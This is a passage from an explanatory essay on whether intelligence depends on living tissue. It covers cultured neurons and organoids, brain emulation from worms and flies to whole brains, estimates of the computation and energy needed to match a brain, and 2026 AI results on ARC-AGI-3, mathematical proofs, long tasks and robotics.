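Most of the criticism was about the word "sentience" in the title. The paper defines it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, which does not require any feeling. *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), a letter with 30 signatories, described a "widespread negative reaction from the scientific community". One scientist told the Science Media Centre that the results were interesting and important but were "simple" circuit responses, not the intelligence in a dish of science fiction. Kagan and colleagues replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had meant the term to be deflationary, that it has a technical meaning in their field, and that researchers have used at least 71 definitions of intelligence.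 They are entitled to define their terms, but most readers take "sentience" to mean the ability to feel, which the experiment did not test.

The result is also not evidence that living tissue has an advantage over software at Pong. Scientific American pointed out that programs from the AI company DeepMind had mastered the game years earlier. A later study by Moein Khajehnejad, Kagan and colleagues gave three standard learning programs only as much practice as a culture gets in 20 minutes, about 70 rallies, and found that the cultures improved more. This fits the view that neurons learn from less experience, which matters to the argument that living tissue is needed in practice. But those programs were designed to learn from a great deal of practice. A program can also play thousands of simulated games in the time a culture takes to play one, so its need for more practice hardly matters for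 this task.

### Organoids and a computer with cells inside

Researchers have since moved on to organoids, three-dimensional clusters of neurons a few millimetres across. In 2023 Hongwei Cai, Feng Guo and colleagues at Indiana University described Brainoware, a device that uses an organoid as part of a computer. They turned sounds into patterns of electrical pulses, sent these into a human brain organoid, and recorded its response. An ordinary program then learned to interpret the recordings. In this arrangement, called reservoir computing, the organoid is the reservoir. It turns each input into a complicated pattern, and the program has to learn only how to interpret that pattern.

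The team used 240 recordings of eight men pronouncing Japanese vowels, and the device had to tell which man was speaking. It was right 51% of the time at first and 78% after two days of training, compared with 12.5% for guessing. When the researchers gave the organoid a drug that blocks changes in synapses, the device did not improve, which suggests that the organoid itself had changed during training. Much of the initial 51%, though, could come from the program, which can learn to tell speakers apart using almost any system that responds differently to different sounds. Telling eight speakers apart is also easy for software.

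In 2026 Ash Robbins, Mircea Teodorescu and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz, reported training mouse organoids to balance a simulated pole on a moving cart, a standard exercise for learning programs. A program tracked each organoid's performance and, when it was poor, chose which neurons to stimulate. The organoids met the researchers' performance standard in about 46% of training cycles, compared with about 4.5% when the training signals were random. The improvement disappeared after a rest of about 45 minutes.

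Cortical Labs began selling the CL1 in 2025, at about $35,000. It contains human neurons on a chip with 59 electrodes, along with the pumps, filters and temperature control that keep them alive for up to six months. In early 2026 the company showed neurons on a CL1 playing the shooting game Doom. New Scientist reported that the neurons did better than a player acting at random but much worse than good human players. This was a demonstration, not a controlled experiment, and it used software that learned to translate between the game and the cells, so some of the improvement may have come from the software.

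The electricity these devices use bears on the claim that living tissue is more efficient. A rack of 30 CL1 units draws roughly 850 to 1,000 watts, or about 30 watts per unit, which is more than an entire human brain uses. Almost all of it goes to life support and electronics. A brain runs 86 billion neurons on 17 watts, so at the same rate each unit's 800,000 neurons need less than a thousandth of a watt. A much larger culture could share one life-support system among many more neurons and might compare better with software, but nobody has built one. Oxygen spreads only a fraction of a millimetre through living tissue, so without blood vessels the cells in the middle of a large organoid die.

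### When would living tissue be a machine intelligence?

The altered macaques can solve problems, and so could a child from a selected embryo, but neither is a case of machine intelligence. The macaques are enhanced animals, and the child would be an enhanced person even if Hsu's full estimate were right.

A CL1, a computer containing cultured neurons, is clearly a machine, but each culture has learned only one simple task, and only for a short time. General intelligence would require a single culture to learn many unfamiliar tasks without forgetting earlier ones.

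The tissue itself would also have to solve the problems. Researchers can check this by replacing the cells with something simpler, such as random signals or a small program that responds to each input in a fixed way, and keeping everything else the same. If the device still works, the software around the cells is solving the problems. Kagan and colleagues ran controls of this kind for Pong. Such controls would be even more important for claims about harder tasks, which usually need more sophisticated software to connect the cells to the problem.

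An intermediate possibility is to grow a large piece of brain outside a body, letting human genes determine most of its structure. In 2022 Sergiu Pașca's group at Stanford transplanted human organoids into the brains of newborn rats, where they received a blood supply and grew much larger than they do in a dish. The researchers trained the rats to associate stimulation of the human neurons with water, and the rats then licked for water when those neurons were stimulated. A brain that grew to full size in some similar way, with senses and years of experience, might well be intelligent. However, the more closely engineers copied human development, the less they would have designed themselves, and the stronger the reasons would be to treat the result as a person.

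Living tissue would support the practical-dependence view only if software needed far more energy for the same tasks, even after counting the electricity used to keep the cells alive.

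## Simulating a nervous system, and what it costs

Engineers who simulate neurons instead of growing them have to calculate whatever part of the chemistry matters, so simulation is the most direct way to find out how much computation a brain's abilities take. An emulation is a simulation of a particular nervous system detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, add that it must produce the behaviour for the same internal reasons as the original. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary, which can copy the writer's style but, when asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, will probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would recall the memory or report that it was missing.

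### What an emulation needs

An emulation has four main ingredients:

1. A wiring diagram, or connectome, which lists the neurons and the synapses between them. Researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.
2. A model of each cell, which gives its response to any input.
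3. The strengths of the connections. The photographs show where a synapse is and how big it is, but not how strongly it affects the next cell. Researchers have to measure this in living tissue or estimate it.
4. A body and a world, so that the simulated neurons receive sensations and their output moves something.

The simplest common model of a spiking cell is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Its voltage V follows one equation:

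τ × dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + R × I

Here I is the incoming current, R is the membrane's electrical resistance, V₀ is the resting voltage, and τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to rest. When V reaches a threshold, the model neuron fires and V drops back. Simulating one millisecond of this takes between 4 and 40 arithmetic operations. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which calculates the flow of sodium and potassium through the membrane, takes from a few hundred to more than a thousand operations for the same millisecond. More detailed models divide the cell into compartments, each with its own ion channels, and the number of operations rises with the number of compartments. Simulating individual atoms is so slow that researchers can usually simulate only a few billionths of a second. Zanichelli and colleagues expect atomic simulations to supply measurements for simpler models, not to simulate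 brains.

Wiring diagrams are getting cheaper. Tracing one neuron cost about $16,500 in the first worm project and costs about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Mapping a mammal's brain is still expensive. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that photographing a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and correcting the tracing another $7–21 billion. Better software may sharply cut the cost of correction. One recent system makes it 84 times as fast, according to its developers.

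### A worm with a known wiring diagram

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has about 300 neurons. John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published its wiring diagram in 1986. Nobody has yet reproduced its full behaviour in a simulation. The website of the State of Brain Emulation Report (2025) gives "Still no convincing digital worm" as the sceptics' complaint.

One reason is that the wiring diagram has no connection strengths, and researchers have directly recorded the electrical activity of only a few of the cells. Another is that signals often differ from what the wiring predicts, as Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues found in 2023 when they activated the worm's neurons with light and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of them. This is partly because neurons also release neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can act on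 cells the neuron doesn't touch. The worm makes more than 300 of these, and no simulation of the worm includes them. This supports Chirimuuta's point that a model of electrical signals alone leaves out chemistry that affects what a nervous system does.

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, combined models of the worm's cells with a model of its body. The simulated worm can crawl, but it can't yet follow a smell, find a comfortable temperature or learn. In the published version, signals went from the neurons to the body but not back.

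In 2024 Mengdi Zhao and colleagues built BAAIWorm, a model in which a worm's nervous system, body and surroundings affect one another. They simulated 136 of the worm's neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and connected them to a body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm senses an attractive chemical and zigzags towards it, as real worms do. The team chose the connection strengths to make the neurons' activity match recordings, so that match is partly built in. Their deletion tests are more informative: the worm moved forward less well when they removed the synapses or the neurons' branches. The model leaves out more than half the neurons and every behaviour except moving towards the chemical.

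Quilee Simeon and colleagues instead trained artificial networks with no biological detail on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict a worm's neural activity about 20 steps (roughly 14 seconds) ahead. Every doubling of the data cut the error by a factor of 1.57. The team estimated that predicting 180 steps ahead would take about 30 times as much data, or recordings from some 8,400 worms.

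A home computer has enough power and memory to simulate the worm. Progress has been slow because researchers have lacked measurements, so it is not evidence that emulation takes too much computing power. The slow progress does show that a wiring diagram alone is not enough to emulate a nervous system.

### The fruit fly

The fruit fly is a better test, because researchers have mapped the wiring of one fly's whole brain. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used this map to model more than 127,400 neurons with over 50 million synapses. They used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, based the strength of each connection on its number of synapses, and used each cell's probable transmitter to decide whether it excites or inhibits others. The only number they adjusted was the effect of a single synapse. They set it so that activating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second made a motor neuron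 that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

They then used the model to predict things they had not fitted: which neurons would respond to sugar, water or bitter tastes, which ones a fly needs to feed or groom its antennae, and which ones would trigger these actions if activated. They tested 164 predictions by recording from, silencing and activating neurons in real flies, and 91% were correct. One of the correct predictions was the new finding that a little-understood group of taste neurons discourages feeding.

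Shiu and colleagues could not have fitted 164 results by tuning a single number, so this is good evidence that wiring determines much of these behaviours. The score would be less impressive if most of the correct answers were the same, because always giving that answer would also score well. The model leaves out learning and direct electrical connections between cells, treats dopamine as simple excitation, and has neurons that are silent until something stimulates them. It also has nothing corresponding to hunger, although a hungry fly will eat food that a fed fly ignores. Feeding and grooming also involve fairly short routes from sense organs to muscles.

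Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) showed that training a model on a task can make up for some missing measurements. They modelled about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system without knowing the strengths of their connections. They trained the network to detect movement in film clips, adjusting the strengths but keeping the wiring fixed. Some of its cells then responded only to movement in particular directions, as the corresponding cells do in real flies. The model did much worse when the team scrambled the wiring or shuffled which cells excite and which inhibit.

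Several groups have built detailed simulated fly bodies. Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) made one that walks and flies realistically under the control of an ordinary artificial neural network. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly body directed by a version of Shiu's model. A small set of the model's output neurons selected and steered the movements, while separate software worked out how to move the legs. This is progress towards a complete emulation, but the realistic walking is not evidence that the simulated brain can control the legs itself.

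### Mouse and human brains

Nobody has a complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain. The largest traced piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons, and people have fully checked only about 2% of them. Modellers of mammal brains therefore have to infer most of the wiring.

The Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005, modelled part of a young rat's cortex with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. The team placed model cells at realistic densities, connected cells whose branches came close together, and removed connections until their numbers matched measurements. The model reproduced the results of several laboratory experiments. Critics object that its wiring is only statistically realistic. A model with very different settings can also produce similar activity, so a match doesn't prove that the modellers have found the right mechanism.

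Yazan Billeh, Anton Arkhipov and colleagues (2020) at the Allen Institute in Seattle modelled a column of mouse visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons, surrounded by about 179,000 simple ones. They showed the model moving stripes and compared its firing rates and its preferences for particular angles and directions with recordings from live mice. The comparison led to predictions about the cortex's wiring, some of which other laboratories confirmed. In 2023 Atle Rimehaug and colleagues found that the model did not reproduce the pattern of currents across the layers of the cortex. They improved it by adjusting connection strengths and adding feedback from other areas. The mismatch they found shows that a model can have the right firing rates without the right currents.

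Size is no longer the main obstacle to simulating a brain. In November 2025 a Japanese and American team reported running a model of the whole mouse cortex, with about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the supercomputer Fugaku. Each simulated second took about 32 seconds. Wenlian Lu, Jianfeng Feng and colleagues had already simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as in a human brain, with 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics chips. Their model ran between 65 and 119 times slower than real time. They inferred its wiring from brain scans whose smallest unit is a three-millimetre cube containing hundreds of thousands of neurons, so the model does not reproduce the wiring of a real brain. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a true emulation of a human brain "likely a few decades away".

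### How much detail is enough?

David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London (2021) measured the complexity of a single cortical neuron by training an artificial network to imitate a detailed computer model of a large cell from a rat's cortex. They fed random spikes into the model's synapses, and the network had to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when the cell would fire. It needed between five and eight layers of units to do this well. When the researchers removed the model's NMDA receptors, which let a branch of the cell respond disproportionately to several inputs at once, one hidden layer was enough.

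This result suggests that a neuron does far more than add up its inputs. But the size of the imitating network is a poor measure of how much computation the cell requires, because that size depends on the kind of network used. In 2023 Aaron Spieler, Anna Levina and colleagues imitated the same model cell with a neuron-like unit whose internal values fade slowly. It needed fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers, whereas the earlier network needed millions. Both teams imitated a computer model, so neither could capture any feature of real neurons that the model lacks.

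Whole circuits may be less sensitive to detail than single cells. Arkhipov and colleagues (2018) modelled 45,000 neurons in one layer of the mouse visual cortex. When they replaced the detailed cells with very simple ones, the model still did satisfactorily on many measurements, although it matched the experiments less exactly. The rules for which cells connect to which mattered much more than the detail of the cells. Billeh's team also built its column with both detailed and simple cells, using the same wiring, and the two versions had similar distributions of firing rates.

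These comparisons only moderately favour the software view, because they test a circuit's response to a picture over a few seconds, while chemistry matters most for slower changes such as learning, mood and sleep. Nobody has compared simple and detailed models of an animal learning an unfamiliar task.

### How much computation would match a brain?

In 2020 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith collected estimates of how many operations a second a computer would need to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. His report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, covers four methods of making these estimates.

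The first is to count what the brain's parts do. A human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and an average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 operations each time a spike crosses a synapse, the range is:

10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ operations a second, up to 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷

Another method starts from a part of the brain whose job a program can already do. Moravec estimated that a computer could do the work of the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, with about 10⁹ operations a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 10¹⁴ operations a second for the whole brain. This assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computation per gram as the retina.

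Physics also sets an upper limit on the brain's operations per second. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, an amount known as Landauer's limit, so a brain that uses 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more operations than that. Carlsmith's remaining method estimates how much information the brain moves from place to place, but he gave it little weight because researchers have not developed it far.

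He concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10²¹. He stressed that finding the software might be much harder than getting the hardware.

The table converts these estimates and two older ones into electricity use. It assumes a chip that does 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second and draws 700 watts, roughly the specification of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip from 2022. The older estimates come from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for brain emulation.

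| Basis of the estimate | Operations a second | Chips | Power for the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's more-likely-than-not figure | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 700 watts |
| Top of the range from counting spikes | 10¹⁷ | 100 | 70 kilowatts |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | 700 kilowatts |
| Beniaguev's network for every neuron | 10²¹ | 1 million | 700 megawatts |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, chemical concentrations | 10²⁵ | 10 billion | 7 terawatts |

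Real simulations don't reach a chip's top speed because moving data between chips and memory takes longer than the arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues consider this the main hardware problem in simulating brains the size of a mammal's. If Lu and colleagues' simulation had sped up in proportion to the number of chips, it would have needed about 900,000 to run in real time. That is far more than the table suggests for a simple spiking model, though their chips were older and slower.

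### An estimate for the chemistry

The last row of the table above gives a rough whole-brain version of the estimate missing from Chirimuuta's resource argument. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed a model that tracks the concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules in many separate compartments of every cell. At the H100's efficiency, running such a model of a human brain would use about twice the electricity the whole world generates.

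This supports her conclusion for a complete brain at that level of detail, but not for a single circuit. A circuit of 86,000 neurons, a millionth of the brain's total, would need about 10¹⁹ operations a second, which takes 10,000 chips and 7 megawatts. That is expensive, but several companies already use more. The estimate is old and leaves out the time it takes to move data, so the true number might be much larger.

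Much of that cost comes from the inefficiency of present chips. At Landauer's limit, 10²⁵ bit erasures a second would take only 30 kilowatts. A digital chip erases many bits for each operation, but even at a thousand bits per operation, the minimum would be 30 megawatts. No law of physics therefore makes the simulation unaffordable, although engineers may never build chips that come close to this limit.

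The most uncertain part of the estimate is whether a model needs so many compartments and such frequent updates. Carlsmith argued that most chemical signals add little to the total because they act more slowly and less precisely than spikes. For illustration, a model that tracked 1,000 substances in each of 86 billion neurons, updating each substance ten times a second with ten operations per update, would need about 10¹⁶ operations a second, a billion times less than Sandberg and Bostrom's figure. This figure would be much too low if learning depends on exactly where in a dendrite a molecule is released, and there is good evidence that some learning does.

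### Energy for each second and for each task

Chirimuuta quotes a 2025 paper by Sharna Jamadar and colleagues, who write that a large computing cluster, at about 2 megawatts, uses "up to six orders of magnitude more power" than the brain with its 17 watts. Dividing the two figures gives:

2,000,000 / 17 ≈ 118,000

The gap is five orders of magnitude, not six, which would require a cluster that draws 17 megawatts. Some supercomputers draw that much, but the one in the comparison does not.

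The ratio also doesn't measure how much work the brain and the cluster do, because a watt is a unit of energy used per second. If a task takes a person an hour, their brain uses 17 × 3,600 ≈ 61,000 joules, while the cluster uses 7.2 billion joules in the same time. The cluster therefore uses 118,000 times as much energy per task as the brain if it completes one such task in that hour, the same amount if it completes 118,000, and less if it completes more.

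Copying a brain neuron by neuron takes far more energy than a real brain uses. If each of Lu and colleagues' chips drew about 300 watts, their simulation used at least 270 million joules for each simulated second, compared with 17 joules for a real brain. Simulating an hour would take about 270,000 kilowatt-hours, and the model still couldn't complete the task.

Software that doesn't copy a brain may use less energy than a person would for the same task. In August 2025 Google reported that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and idle machines. That is 864 joules, or what a brain uses in about 51 seconds. If a person would need five minutes to write an equally good answer, their brain would use about six times as much energy as Gemini did. The rest of the body needs energy too, and a whole person at rest uses about five times as much power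 as the brain alone.

Google's figure is for a short request and leaves out training. A program that works on a problem for hours uses far more. MIT Technology Review put the energy used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at 50 million kilowatt-hours. A human brain uses about 3,000 kilowatt-hours in twenty years, so the training used as much energy as the brains of nearly 17,000 people use while growing up. But OpenAI had to train the model only once, and could then run copies of it for millions of users.

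## What present AI systems show

The most capable AI systems at the end of 2026 are artificial neural networks that engineers train on text, pictures and problems with checkable answers, rather than copies of a brain. The software view and its rivals disagree about whether such programs can solve a wide range of unfamiliar problems at an affordable cost. So far, the programs have done very well at games and mathematics but much less well at open-ended projects and physical work.

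### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based computer games without instructions. A player must experiment to work out the rules and the goal, then plan how to win. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve every game, and the foundation tested about 500 members of the public to measure how many moves they need.

When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%. In September, OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the record when it gets too long.

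TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison between the two models is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%. Astra's 99.9% seems fairer for comparing a model with a person, since people remember what they were thinking a move ago. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described how settings raised Sol's score too.

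Lack of memory seems to have been the main obstacle. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, and its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness but from 96.7% to 99.9% with the other harness. This supports Park's view that language models need an added memory for single events, and the memory that helped here was software.

Astra also learned quickly. At its highest effort, with the Provider Adapter, it used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It invented a shorthand for recording object positions and the steps of a plan. ARC Prize had expected people to remain better at learning from few moves.

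But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize is "not claiming that it is AGI". The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, while ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 per game and estimated that the electricity equivalent of a player's brain would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. Software that people can run offline is improving too. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Tufa Labs won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, and that all the winning programs are open source.

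### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

In July 2025 the best system solved about 5% of the research-level problems in Tier 4 of FrontierMath. In September 2026 Astra solved 42 of the 43 problems in a corrected version, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports as 98%. OpenAI funded the test, so solutions to previously unsolved problems are better evidence of what AI systems can do.

De Toffoli and Duede (2026) recount in *After Math* that OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September. The problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems worth $1 million each, is whether the equations for a flowing fluid can break down, with the speed growing without limit in a finite time. People had done some of the preparatory work. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had described his progress with Levent Alpöge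 hours before the announcement, and their work built on a programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had made with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, implies that prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers had accepted the result.

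Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that these checks do not explain the proof. A Lean check can also mislead readers about an accompanying written proof. Torres cites a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. The Riemann proof avoids this problem because it has no written version. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked the Riemann proof as the least well digested of three results announced that day. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard, quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), noted that no human yet fully understands it.

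It is hard to say how much of the achievement belongs to the program. Alpöge guided Claude for months and chose the approach, though he wrote that Claude outpaced him near the end. In October, OpenAI released 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. One was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step toward the full Riemann hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told the Hindustan Times (*AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*) that the proof combines many ideas people had already toyed with. By mid-November, independent mathematicians had not yet checked many of the October results.

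Blind search can't explain the Riemann proof. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that one team compressed it to about 76,000 lines. With only ten options at each line, there would be 10⁷⁶⁰⁰⁰ candidates of that length. Whoever chose the steps must have had a good sense of which were promising, and Claude chose a great many of them.

### Long tasks and open-ended work

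METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can finish. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to the systems. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR's figure was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In the spring of 2026, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and put its time horizon at 16 hours or more.

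METR warns that it cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with its present tasks. A system with a 16-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take a person 16 hours, and it cannot necessarily do everything a person does in two working days. Unlike much of people's work, the tasks have clear criteria for success.

Small error rates matter more as tasks get longer. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time, and never notices its mistakes, will finish ten steps correctly 60% of the time and fifty steps only 8% of the time. According to OpenAI, the model it launched in November answered 62.5% of a set of financial analysts' questions correctly on all five attempts (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). Its average accuracy on a single attempt is therefore between 62.5% and about 91%, since 0.91⁵ ≈ 0.625. Even at the top of that range,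 it would be wrong about one time in ten, and someone would need to check its work.

Research results can't be checked against an answer key. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended similarly. There were only two cases, the original authors may have preferred their own approach, and newer models have appeared since. But the contrast with the Riemann proof makes sense, because a proof checker can determine with certainty whether each step is valid, and nothing comparable exists for judging whether a research finding is interesting or well supported.

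Physical work is harder still. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes a test in which nine language models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid robot, after five practice runs at each task. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, completing 61 of 100 attempts, and played a toy piano perfectly. None of the models got any laundry into a washing machine, mostly because the robot could not grasp things. Some such failures come from the controls rather than the model. When other researchers improved the software connecting Astra to a pair of real robotic arms, it went from standing three bottles upright in 5 of 10 attempts to doing so in all 10. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, though a child can do it in a few seconds.

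### Learning from much less

A child who hears 15,000 words a day will have heard about 55 million by the age of ten. Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022, learned from more than a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), some 20,000 times as many. A person who read 250 words a minute without sleeping for 80 years would get through only about 10 billion words.

If the comparison includes everything a child sees, a ten-year-old has had about 200 times as much data as Chinchilla. The eyes send the brain roughly 10 million bits a second, or about 2 × 10¹⁵ bits over ten years of waking life, and Chinchilla's training text comes to about 10¹³ bits. But people who are blind from birth learn to speak and reason well, so most of the visual data can't be essential for learning to do so.

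Evolution also gives children a head start, but better training methods can make up for part of it. In 2023 Alex Warstadt and colleagues challenged researchers to train language models on at most 100 million words, and the best entries beat some models trained on trillions of words on tests of language. Those tests covered much less than a ten-year-old can do.

Children's ability to learn from less data than AI systems supports the practical-dependence view only if living tissue is the reason for it. Nobody yet knows whether the reason is their chemistry, their inherited wiring, or their ability to choose what to look at and try things out, and a program could copy the last two.

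The parameters of most models stay fixed after training. A model can learn the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game by playing it, but it remembers them only as long as its notes or stored reasoning last. A person who has learned to drive, by contrast, doesn't need to reread notes before each trip. Astra's scores suggest that notes can substitute for much of memory, but it is unclear whether they can replace years of experience in a job.

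### What more parameters buy

Scaling laws are formulas for how a network's error falls as it grows. For language models, the error L is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to a large number of training runs:

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the error that would remain in an infinitely large model with infinite data, because nobody can fully predict what people will write next. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, so L ≈ 1.94. Ten times as many of both would take about a hundred times as much computation and lower L to about 1.81. On average, the probability the model assigns to the right token would rise from 14% to 16%.

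This gain may be larger than it looks, because errors in guessing words are a poor measure of ability. Guessing the last word of a detective story may require knowing who did it, so a tiny fall in error can reflect a large gain in understanding the plot. The law predicts L reliably, but it has no term for the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Recent gains also did not come from size alone. OpenAI credits Astra to long research on both initial training and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The earlier claim that general intelligence simply grows with the number of parameters is therefore still unproven.

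People often compare parameters with synapses. The largest models whose developers publish their size have a trillion parameters or somewhat more, and a human brain has a hundred to a thousand times as many synapses. But only part of the brain handles language. If that part is about 6% of the cortex, it has a billion neurons and between one and ten trillion synapses. That would be about as many synapses as a large language model has parameters.

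A mouse's cortex has roughly 10¹¹ synapses, and OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 1.75 × 10¹¹ parameters. Comparing these totals is not very informative, since GPT-3 can write an essay and a mouse can find food in a field. A synapse stores perhaps five bits, while engineers usually store a parameter in 16 or 32 bits during training. A chip can also quickly reuse the same parameter for every word in a text, while a synapse stays in one place and passes on a signal about once a second.

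### Bees, ravens and GPT-3 on one scale

In 2022 Jacob Cannell tried to compare animals and neural networks by the total computation used to train them. His formula is P = C × T, where P is the total computation, C is the number of operations per second and T is the training time in seconds. For an animal, T is roughly the time it takes to grow up. A honeybee has about 10⁹ synapses, which Cannell assumed work 100 times a second for the million seconds the bee takes to mature, so P is about 10¹⁷ operations.

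| System | Operations in training | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 10¹⁷ | Foraging and navigation |
| AlexNet (2012) | 5 × 10¹⁷ | Classifying photographs |
| AlphaGo (2016) | 5 × 10²⁰ | Professional-level Go |
| Cat | 2 × 10²¹ | Hunting, play |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² | Using tools, planning |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | Many language tasks |
| Human | 10²⁵ | General intelligence |

The order is about what one would expect, and Cannell used it to predict that AI would match people between 2026 and 2032. It also supports the view that machine intelligence can be built in software, because the same rule covers living tissue and silicon and doesn't include the material as a factor.

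Several of the choices in this scale are arbitrary, however. Neurons fire about once a second on average, and Cannell multiplied the human total by 100 to make their occasional signals comparable with the constant arithmetic of a chip. Without that factor the human total is 10²³, and GPT-3 ranks above humans. There is no agreed way to decide whether a Go program is more intelligent than a cat, so the order of the last column is Cannell's judgement. Cannell also leaves out the computation that evolution did, on the grounds that a genome is too small to hold much of a brain's knowledge, but it could still hold a very good way of learning.

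Cannell included the machines that secured the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which performed about 5 × 10²⁸ operations and learned nothing. His rule therefore applies only to systems that use their computation well, which is hard to judge without seeing what they can do. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice Cannell's figure for a person, but GPT-4's time horizon was 3.5 minutes. Reaching the human total was evidently not enough to match human ability, though Cannell had allowed that new methods might also be needed.

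### Do the tests measure something narrower?

Many sceptics accept the results but deny that they show general intelligence. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* suggests that the ability to prove the Riemann Hypothesis may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Buckmaster called the Navier–Stokes result a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the 1997 match won by a computer that could only play chess.

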